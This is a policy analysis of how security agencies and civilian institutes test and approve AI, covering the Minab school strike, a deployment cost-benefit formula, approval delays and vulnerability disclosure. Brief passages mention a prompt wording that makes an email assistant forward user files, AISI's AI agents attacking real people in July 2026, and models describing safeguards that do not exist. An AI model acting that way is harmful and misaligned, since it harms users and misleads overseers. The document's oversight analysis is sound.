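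Elsen may be right about AI in general, but testers have to decide about one tool at a time. If China has a good translation model, that is a reason to want a good one too, but it doesn't justify using a bad one.

Staff who wait too long for approval may also find their own tools, which Britain's NCSC has warned about as "shadow AI". There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens in intelligence agencies. *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, a 2025 opinion article in Reason, gives the nearest example. It describes junior staff at the Department of Government Efficiency using AI on sensitive federal data, perhaps without supervision. But they had permission, so this is evidence of weak supervision rather than slow approval.

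Existing methods also fail, so an AI system's error rate should be compared with that of whatever the agency does now, not with zero. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Radar had not detected it, and a loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). However, nobody has shown that AI would have spotted this drone, and soldiers had already warned their commanders that the building was vulnerable.

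Good measurements of what AI adds would strengthen the case for speed, but they are hard to find. In 2019 the DIA asked a start-up to map fentanyl trafficking. Reason reports that its AI found twice as many companies involved in illegal activity as conventional methods did, and five times as many people. These figures don't show how many of those people were really traffickers, and wrongly flagging more people would have made the figures higher.

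### The case for assurance

Some errors can't be undone. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the military area by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* attributes these details to a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials.

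*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military used Palantir's Maven system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target in the Minab school strike, but they all trusted the same wrong record (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*).

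Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. None of these accounts shows that an AI system decided to attack a school. But people and AI could both be to blame, because some people can leave a record out of date while others trust software to catch the mistake.

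An ordinary accuracy test of Maven might not have prevented this, since the software may have worked as its makers intended. A better test would have planted fifty outdated records among the targets and counted how many the software and the reviewers together caught. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the function told Bloomberg it had already found anomalies. This suggests such a check was feasible before the war.

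The military had also cut back a human check by reducing Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that it refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the school. It is unclear whether anyone used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

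The planners reportedly had days, and a basic check need not have taken long. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes half an hour, twenty analysts could check 1,000 targets in about 25 working hours each.

Errors also spread when many agencies share a model. If ten agencies use the same translation model and it translates a regional expression for "bring the wedding forward" as "begin the attack", all ten might send the same warning, and a minister could mistake the repeated error for independent confirmation. Deliberate attacks can spread in a similar way between AI agents that work together, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission by the Washington think tank FDD.

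Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find and correct. Drivers complain when a map app sends them the wrong way, but someone an intelligence model wrongly marks as a suspect will probably never know. Agencies therefore need testing to find many of the faults that an ordinary company would hear about from its customers.

Even known mistakes can stay hidden from people who could learn from them. In October 2026, anonymous sources said the Pentagon planned to hold back its report on Minab until after the midterm elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The report was still unpublished in late November, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, which cited The Atlantic.

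Apart from Minab, few failures are publicly known. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* reports that an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, said one AI programme "was confidently wrong" because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. In February 2024, the US military struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria and later said that machine learning had helped to identify them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has a file on these strikes, but that doesn't show that AI caused any mistakes. No agency seems to publish a count of errors by its intelligence AI, so few cases may be known because the systems work well, because agencies keep errors secret, or both.

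### A worked example

Take the message sorter, the model that ranks intercepted messages for a signals agency. The agency could start using it today or test it for three months first. To keep the units simple, count everything in months of the sorter's normal benefit. The agency should test first if

**(p0 − p1) × L > v × t + c**

The symbols mean:

- p0 is the chance of a serious failure without testing, say 10%
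- p1 is the chance with testing, including repairs to whatever the tests find, say 4%
- L is the cost of a serious failure
- v is the benefit per month, which is 1 by definition
- t is the delay, 3 months
- c is the cost of the testing itself, say 0.5.

The left side is the expected loss that testing avoids. Testing lowers the chance of failure by six percentage points, so this is 0.06 × L. The right side is what the agency gives up to test, which is three months of benefit plus staff and computing time worth another half month, or 3.5 in total. The two sides are equal when L is about 58 (3.5 divided by 0.06).

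Testing is therefore worth the delay if the harm from a serious failure would outweigh about 58 months of the sorter's benefits. No failure would do nearly that much harm if the sorter only ranked complaints about the staff canteen, but the agency should test it if a failure could make staff miss a warning of a bombing.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Testing pays once L exceeds |
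|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.5 ÷ 0.06 | 58 months |
| Weak tests that only lower the risk to 8% | 3.5 ÷ 0.02 | 175 months |
| Equally good tests that take one month | 1.5 ÷ 0.06 | 25 months |
| A quick one-month test that lowers the risk to 7% | 1.5 ÷ 0.03 | 50 months |
| A crisis that triples the sorter's monthly benefit | 9.5 ÷ 0.06 | 158 months |

A delay for weak tests is harder to justify because the agency waits just as long for a third of the protection. If the tests find nothing that anyone can fix, p1 equals p0 and no value of L justifies the delay.

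The quick test is a middle option between no testing and the full test. It is the best choice if the harm from a failure equals between 50 and about 67 months of benefit. If the harm is greater, the full test's extra protection is worth the two additional months.

#### When ten agencies share the sorter

Suppose ten agencies want the same sorter, and each would lose 30 months of benefit if it failed. No agency would test it alone, because 30 is less than 58.

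Together they could lose 300 months of benefit. But if all ten wait for one shared test, they give up 30 months of benefit, which brings the total lost by testing to 30.5. The test would avoid an expected loss of only 0.06 × 300, or 18. On these numbers, sharing the model isn't enough to justify the delay, because the benefit lost by waiting grows along with the possible loss.

The difference comes from all ten failing at once. Normally, if one agency misses a warning, another may catch it. If all ten share a blind spot, there is no backup, and each might lose 60 months of benefit instead of 30. The total loss is then 600 months, the expected saving is 36 months, and the test is worthwhile. An agency that decides alone could easily miss this, because most of the extra loss falls on the other nine.

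#### What the formula leaves out

The biggest practical problem is that nobody knows p0 and p1 for a new system. In the original example, the threshold would be 350 months if testing lowered the risk by one percentage point and 23 months if it lowered the risk by fifteen. The formula is still useful, because officials who disagree about a delay can use it to find out whether they disagree about the risk, the stakes or the quality of the tests.

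A harder problem is that the people harmed by a mistake may not be the people who benefit from speed. The children killed in Minab gained nothing from faster target lists. Weighing their deaths against analysts' time is a moral judgement, and a government could reasonably refuse to do it, even where the formula gives a result in favour of speed. The formula also treats a small chance of catastrophe like a modest certain loss, which seems wrong for a mistake that could start a war.

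The simple version also assumes that the probabilities and benefits stay fixed, but an attacker will look for the faults the tests missed. If staff use unapproved tools while they wait, the loss from the delay is greater than v × t. On the other hand, a test may show that the sorter doesn't help anyone, which saves the agency from buying it.

### How long approval takes

Before new software can run on an American military network, an official has to grant it an "authority to operate", which means accepting the remaining security risk. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says approval can take up to two years, so AI models are out of date before they reach users (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*).

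Porchia and Finkenstadt (2025) report in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* that the process typically takes 6 to 18 months, and sometimes 24. These figures are estimates based on 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force staff and on earlier literature, not a measured average.

Much of this time is not spent on testing. One phase has 17 tasks that staff complete one after another in an approvals database. It can take from weeks to more than six months, depending partly on the quality of the documents. Many applicants had little formal training and discovered their mistakes only at the final approval. Some of t in the formula is therefore time in which nobody learns anything about the system, and cutting it would barely reduce safety.

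Some agencies have saved time in these ways. The DIA completed one purchase in 40 days by using a more flexible type of contract, according to SCSP. The Air Force has a "fast track" that puts developers, security experts and assessors in one team and focuses on realistic tests instead of paperwork. Porchia and Finkenstadt say it can take as little as five weeks, though their source dates from 2018.

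Stanley wants AI agents to write the compliance documents. This could save months of typing, but the approving official would need to check that the documents describe the real system, since a model can write a convincing description of a safeguard that doesn't exist.

The best-documented speed-up is in a civilian programme, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies. Approval used to take over a year on average and now takes about five weeks, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme. By July 2025, FedRAMP had approved 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice as many as in the whole previous fiscal year.

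GSA credits the improvement to a new, more automated process called 20x. But only four services had completed its pilot by then, and FedRAMP (2025) gives a similar time, "under five weeks", for ordinary reviews, so most of the improvement probably had other causes. The five-week figure may also exclude the time companies spend preparing.

The pilot had few rules about what companies should submit, and the results ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing", according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. More importantly, neither GSA nor FedRAMP says in these accounts whether services that got quick approval have suffered more security breaches than the others. The accounts therefore include measurements of approval speed, but not of the effect of faster approval on safety.

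Weapons take much longer to deliver. The average time for a major capability has risen to more than 12 years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Even the Pentagon's fast pathways, meant to take no more than five years, are running late because programmes need more time to develop immature technologies. Starting quickly with unproven technology may only move the delay to a later stage.

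The Pentagon has weakened its independent test office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and by September it had 45. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110 fast-pathway projects. The office also lost two divisions, one of which covered emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

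Hegseth argued that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This makes sense when soldiers are in danger because they lack a weapon that already works. But a system that fails in battle adds to operational risk, and the office he cut is the one that would detect such faults beforehand. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked the expertise for it. The auditors identified a higher risk of undocumented faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

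Outsiders would now have more trouble finding such a case. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), senators complained that the test office's annual reports had disappeared from its website.

### Ways to test without waiting so long

**Limited release** gives the system to a few people, for tasks where they can catch its mistakes. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, suggested at the SCSP conference that analysts experiment widely but keep unrefined results away from policymakers. Twenty analysts could use the message sorter's ranking while colleagues still read the low-ranked messages. If this provided 40% of the normal benefit during the three-month delay, the agency would lose 1.8 months of benefit instead of 3, and the full test would be worthwhile once L exceeded about 38. Limited release only works if the trial carries little risk.

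Stanley's bolder version is to get a product to 80%, "find out what's broken, fix it" and repeat. Like the CIA's plan to correct course as it goes, this suits office software but not target selection, where the first sign of a fault may be a strike on a school.

**Continuous monitoring** replaces some of the checks before release with checks during use. At the US Transportation Command, officials are moving from approving each new version of a program to approving the process that produces it. Versions that pass automated checks can then go live without a new application for approval, and officials watch for weaknesses on a real-time dashboard, as Porchia and Finkenstadt describe.

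This works well for known security flaws, but a dashboard of software vulnerabilities won't show that a translation model has become worse at Farsi. For AI, the agency also needs regular accuracy checks on new material, and FDD recommends new security tests after any significant update to an agent's model. Monitoring also has to be fast enough for the system it covers. A weekly check could catch a sorting tool that is getting worse, but it would be too slow for a missile.

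**Reusable security approvals** let one agency rely on another's work. New applications on the Transportation Command's shared platform inherit about 80% of their security controls, so their developers handle only the rest. Progress has been slower across the Pentagon. In 2023 the GAO found that the department had only partly set up a system for units to accept each other's approvals. *So why are ATO timelines still stalling mission software?* (2026), an article that the software company Second Front Systems paid to place, says the department's 2026 AI strategy calls again for units to do this.

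Reusing the first agency's checks saves time, but if that agency overlooks a flaw in the sorter, the other nine will too. They could save most of the time and keep some independence by reusing only the security review and each running a short test on their own messages.

**Shared test ranges** let agencies split the cost of realistic tests and the experts who run them. FDD proposes a national centre for testing AI agents, run by CAISI with the Energy Department's laboratories, for agencies that can't do their own testing. It says its proposals are meant to make adoption "sustainable", not to slow it down. An agency that could book a range for a week would not need to spend two months building one. However, a popular range can have a waiting list, and agencies with unusual data would still need some tests of their own.

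The GAO says good practice is to involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, use digital copies of the system and keep asking users for feedback. Testing then happens while engineers are still building, so it adds less time at the end. The GAO found that Pentagon policy largely omits these practices for the types of programme that account for most of its weapons spending.

**The ability to switch vendors** limits the damage when a model fails or a supplier withdraws it. Both NSPM-11 and the CIA's plans call for several suppliers. If the agency keeps a second sorter tested and ready, it can replace a faulty one in a day, so a failure that might have lasted months does much less harm. The agency can also compare the two models' rankings, and a person should read any message that one ranks first and the other ranks last.

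A second contract alone doesn't provide this, because two products that use the same underlying model could share the same fault. Switching products also doesn't help with a mistake that someone has already acted on, so being able to switch is most useful for systems whose errors people can still reverse.

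## Security-agency units and civilian institutes compared

An AI unit inside a security agency may run tests similar to a civilian institute's, but for different clients and under different overseers.

| Body | Main clients | Legal authority | Access to models | Classified threat intelligence | What it publishes | Yearly budget | Main overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Owners of national security systems, military suppliers | Established by Congress. It advises, but the NSA director can set binding rules for these systems | Voluntary | Yes | Guidance, no test results | Not public | Congress's intelligence committees, inspectors general |
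| Pentagon's AI office | Military and civilian defence staff | Buys and fields systems | By contract | Yes | Announcements, user numbers | Unclear | Congress, GAO, inspectors general |
| CIA | Its own officers | Buys and approves its own systems | By contract | Yes | Speeches, announcements | Secret | Congress's intelligence committees, inspectors general |
| NCSC | British government, companies, public | Advises | Uses some frontier models | Yes | Guidance, threat assessments | Unclear | Intelligence and Security Committee |
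| CAISI | Federal agencies, AI companies | No permanent legal standing | Voluntary | Through other agencies | Guidance, and test results until 2026 | $10 million | Commerce Department, Congress |
| AISI | British ministers, public | Advises | Voluntary | Some | Test results, research, software | About $80 million | Cabinet Office (the science department, DSIT, until its break-up in July 2026), Parliament |
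| INESIA | French regulators and ministries | None of its own | No known access before release | Through its members | Plans so far, rankings promised | Unclear | SGDSN, economy ministry |

None of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model, so they differ less in legal power than one might expect. The important differences are which secrets their testers can use, what else their parent body does with what it learns, and who finds out when the testers get something wrong.

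Research on AI institutes doesn't always separate security-agency units from civilian institutes. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes institutes inside government departments from those independent of government. That puts AISI, CAISI and the NSA's centre in the same group, although a company might report a flaw to one and not another. The title of *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) mentions only the two civilian institutes. Since the June 2026 order, anyone asking what the United States can share about frontier models would also have to consider the NSA, which runs the classified tests.

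### Who can test what

Some tests of AI models require classified information or access to classified systems. The clearest case is nuclear weapons, but testing a model against a classified network also requires access to that network. Biology is less clear-cut. Much of the knowledge is published in journals, but intelligence may show which pathogen a hostile group is working on, and publishing a detailed test result could itself be dangerous.

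However, a civilian can also run secret tests, given a security clearance, a secure room and someone willing to share the secret information. The TRAINS Taskforce, which the civilian institute chaired, worked this way. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations piece that President Trump has since brought testing "in-house". He also writes that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it", which is a problem for secret tests.

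Suppose the NSA's classified benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model counts as "covered" if it solves 60, but 20 of the tasks have the wrong answer recorded. A model that can solve 70% of such tasks would score about 56, so the government would not ask for early access to it. If the tasks were public, outside researchers would probably soon find and report the errors.

Outsiders can check only what a tester publishes. AISI published the number of attempts and the computing limit for its simulated attack, so readers can work out how uncertain a result of 3 in 10 is. It also offers its testing software, Inspect, for free, so other researchers can run similar tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside reviewers for the NSA's benchmark. They could catch the wrong answers without revealing the tasks, though the federation concedes that they would add time and cost.

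Many other tests require no secret information, such as checking whether a chatbot misleads voters or a benefits model turns away eligible people. A signals agency has no special knowledge of benefits, and few claimants would want it to develop that expertise.

### Whose interests count

Suppose GCHQ discovers a flaw in a popular AI email assistant used by both a terrorist group abroad and 200 British hospitals. If GCHQ tells the developer, the hospitals will be protected from the flaw once they install the fix, but GCHQ will lose a way to read the group's email. If GCHQ keeps quiet, the hospitals will remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

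Unlike a civilian institute, GCHQ has a reason to keep some vulnerabilities secret, and so does the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. In 2018 both publicly acknowledged that they "do not disclose every vulnerability" they find.

Britain settles these cases through the Equities Process, in which an "equity" is a flaw that GCHQ knows about. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects how public bodies use surveillance powers, also oversees this process. The starting position is always that disclosure is in the national interest, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. GCHQ can keep a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", as IPCO's *The Equities Process* puts it. Three groups take part:

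1. The Equities Technical Panel consists of experts from across the intelligence agencies.
2. The Equity Board adds people from other departments when necessary. Its chair usually comes from the NCSC.
3. The Equities Oversight Committee, under the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process works and can decide cases that the board passes up.

GCHQ reviews its decisions within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. IPCO began its oversight at the GCHQ director's request, and that oversight has had a legal basis since December 2022.

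Having a defender as chair is a good but limited safeguard, because the defender and the people who want to exploit the flaw have the same employer. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, written for an industry group, objected that the decision-makers seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community. Someone from outside that community, such as a hospital manager, might weigh the email flaw differently.

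In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended keeping the NCSC inside GCHQ. He argued that if it were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This is the best argument for keeping defenders inside a spy agency, and it is probably right about how people behave, since colleagues informally share things they would never send to another ministry. But Parliament could address much of this problem by giving an independent cyber agency a seat on the board and a legal right to see every flaw.

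The American version, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, involves more agencies, although the NSA runs the secretariat under rules the White House published in 2017. SecurityWeek found the two processes very similar, with only government agencies deciding in either country. The American process produces an annual report that may go to Congress, while GCHQ had no public duty to report. Each country exempts flaws that the other has shared, so if the NSA told GCHQ about the email flaw, the British board would not consider whether to disclose it.

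Lawfare's *After the Flood*, by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, says the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell software makers about some flaws because the flaws were so dangerous. Keeping flaws secret can do serious harm. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, which were then used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. War on the Rocks puts the damage at ten billion dollars and says the attacks shut down hospitals.

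#### Flaws that AI finds, and flaws in AI

The British process covers vulnerabilities "found in technology", which is broad enough to include both flaws that an AI model discovers and flaws in the model itself. In the United States, Healey and Daniel argue that the existing process must change because of a coming flood of AI-discovered flaws.

Flaws in AI models fit these procedures badly because the procedures work best when the supplier can fix the product. Suppose GCHQ found a wording that makes the email assistant forward its user's files. The developer could block that wording, but an attacker could try many others. Levy told ITPro that a flaw might be kept secret either because of an overriding intelligence case or because disclosure could make the product's users less secure. The second reason could apply to many weaknesses in AI models, so secrecy might become normal for them. A fair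 compromise would be for GCHQ to tell the developer privately and the public later.

The number of flaws is another problem. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to entries in the public register of software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. If an agency had that many findings, its board would need more than eleven working years to spend an hour on each. The board could rank the findings before reviewing them, because attackers use very few flaws. The same article reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws.

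Deciding case by case can also hide the total risk. In 2019 IPCO saw evidence of careful decisions on individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing their aggregate risk. If GCHQ kept 20 flaws secret and each had a 5% chance per year of an enemy finding it, the chance of an enemy finding at least one within the year would be 64%. With 200 flaws, enemies would find about ten a year on average.

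AI probably raises the 5% as well. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic estimates others will match Mythos within six to 18 months. A rival with a similar model can look for the same flaws, so a flaw that used to stay secret for years might stay secret for only months, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

The White House order of June 2026 that set up the clearinghouse for software flaws does not mention the equities process. The clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, is a joint project of the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, and it discloses flaws through a platform that CISA already used, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown but the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

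The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle might reasonably ask whether the agency may use the flaw before a fix is ready. Britain's NCSC told Townsend that anything outsiders report to it is exempt from the equities process and "will be disclosed". The White House could make the same promise, and companies would then have less reason to withhold reports.

### Who notices failure

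Secret work has to be overseen by people who are allowed to see it. In the United States, these are mainly the House and Senate intelligence committees and the inspectors general, who investigate agencies from inside and can also report to Congress. Senator Warner, for example, said the NSA's director had told him about the Mythos tests, in a briefing no journalist could have requested. But committee members have small staffs, depend on agencies to tell them what to look at, and can't publish much of what they learn. There seems to be no public report by a committee or an inspector general on how well the AI Security Center works.

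Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, adds in the Council on Foreign Relations piece that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. He doubts this White House does, and wants Congress to keep watching how the security agencies use AI. Nguyen wants Congress to go further and write the limits on AI into law.

The US government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. The board had examined a major 2023 breach of Microsoft's email systems and was a natural choice to investigate serious failures involving AI agents.

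Members of Parliament who can see classified material sit on Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). In December 2025 the ISC (2025) welcomed the first steps to fix the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own governance, resources and remit. Between July 2023 and March 2025 it published reports on China and on international partnerships, and worked on inquiries into Iran and cloud technologies. None of these was about AI, though the cloud inquiry may have touched on it, and the committee may have started other inquiries since.

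IPCO oversees how more than 600 public authorities use investigatory powers, according to the prime minister's statement in Parallel Parliament (2025), and it has a panel of technology advisers. In 2019 it planned to start examining in detail the search criteria that GCHQ uses to select intercepted messages. A model that ranks messages does much the same job, so inspectors could reasonably ask to see how it works. But they mainly check whether GCHQ is acting lawfully, and a model that ranks Farsi messages poorly could still be lawful.

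More people can scrutinise civilian institutes than security-agency units, though most of the institutes have access to less information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AISI's accountability as "adequate" because its published evaluations and open software provide more transparency than any voluntary regime. The paper also notes that Parliament has questioned AISI's mandate and independence. It is more critical of the change from "safety" to "security", which it says removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to object.

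When an institute publishes regularly, outsiders can also notice if it stops. Because CAISI had published before, Congress could ask in August 2026 why it had gone quiet. If the NSA stopped testing models, hardly anyone without a clearance would notice.

When AISI's AI agents attacked real people and organisations in July 2026, the institute published the number of runs involved, the models responsible and its own mistakes. The NSA, which had better reasons for secrecy, published no figures for the Mythos tests on classified systems.

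### Choosing a home for the work

The best argument for a security agency is that it knows what attackers are doing and has people who can do the same. It can test a model against a real classified network. Its advice can become a binding rule for the most important systems, and it has enough standing that generals will listen to it. The NSA's centre is also established in law, which makes it harder to abolish. A security agency is probably the best adviser on a poisoned model in an intelligence network.

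Car safety, which the Associated Press describes, may be the best comparison for a civilian institute. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes what happens to the dummies and sets national standards. Because the results are public, manufacturers can dispute them and buyers don't have to trust a secret judgement. An AI institute can work in the same way on harms that involve no attacker, and its only use for a flaw is to get it fixed. But the road safety agency can order manufacturers to meet its standards, whereas CAISI and AISI can only advise.

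Dividing the testing between security agencies and a civilian institute looks better than giving it all to either one. Security agencies would run the tests that need secrets, and the civilian institute would run the rest and publish the results. If a new model is good at hacking, the NSA might use it to attack a copy of a classified network, while CAISI tests it on a simulated company and checks whether it helps with biological weapons. The NSA would then give CAISI an unclassified summary of the test conditions and a rough success rate, which CAISI would publish with its own results.

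Under a division of labour, companies would have to deal with two bodies, and each body might assume that the other had tested something. The balance can also shift towards the stronger partner, as it did between Biden's memorandum of 2024 and Trump's order of June 2026. The arrangement therefore needs written rules on who tests what, and a civilian partner with enough staff to do its share.

### A silent civilian centre and a spy agency that publishes

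Civilian status does not guarantee openness. CAISI is part of a scientific agency and does much of its work without secret information, but it has stopped publishing test results. The NSA, one of the most secretive organisations in the American government, still publishes detailed advice online.

The NSA's guidance on protecting training data helps the agency's own clients, embarrasses nobody and reveals little about its methods. A report that a popular American model helped testers break into a power company could embarrass the model's developer and reveal more about those methods, which may explain why the NSA doesn't seem to have published anything like that. A security agency can therefore be a good source of advice without being a good source of test results.

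CAISI's silence is harder to explain because several things went wrong at about the same time. It lost staff and two directors, its budget is small, and the White House took a greater interest in its work. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. At least one company, then, did not want a weak tester. AISI is also civilian and has no power over developers, but it has kept publishing, with about eight times the money. That suggests resources and political support matter a lot, though two institutes in two countries are too few to show which matters more.

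A duty to publish would help whether the unit sits in a security agency or a civilian institute. Congress could require CAISI to release each evaluation within, for example, 90 days, unless its director gives the relevant committees a written reason for withholding it. The NSA could follow the same rule with a longer deadline and an unclassified summary. Officials could still withhold a result that would help an attacker, but they would have to sign the decision.
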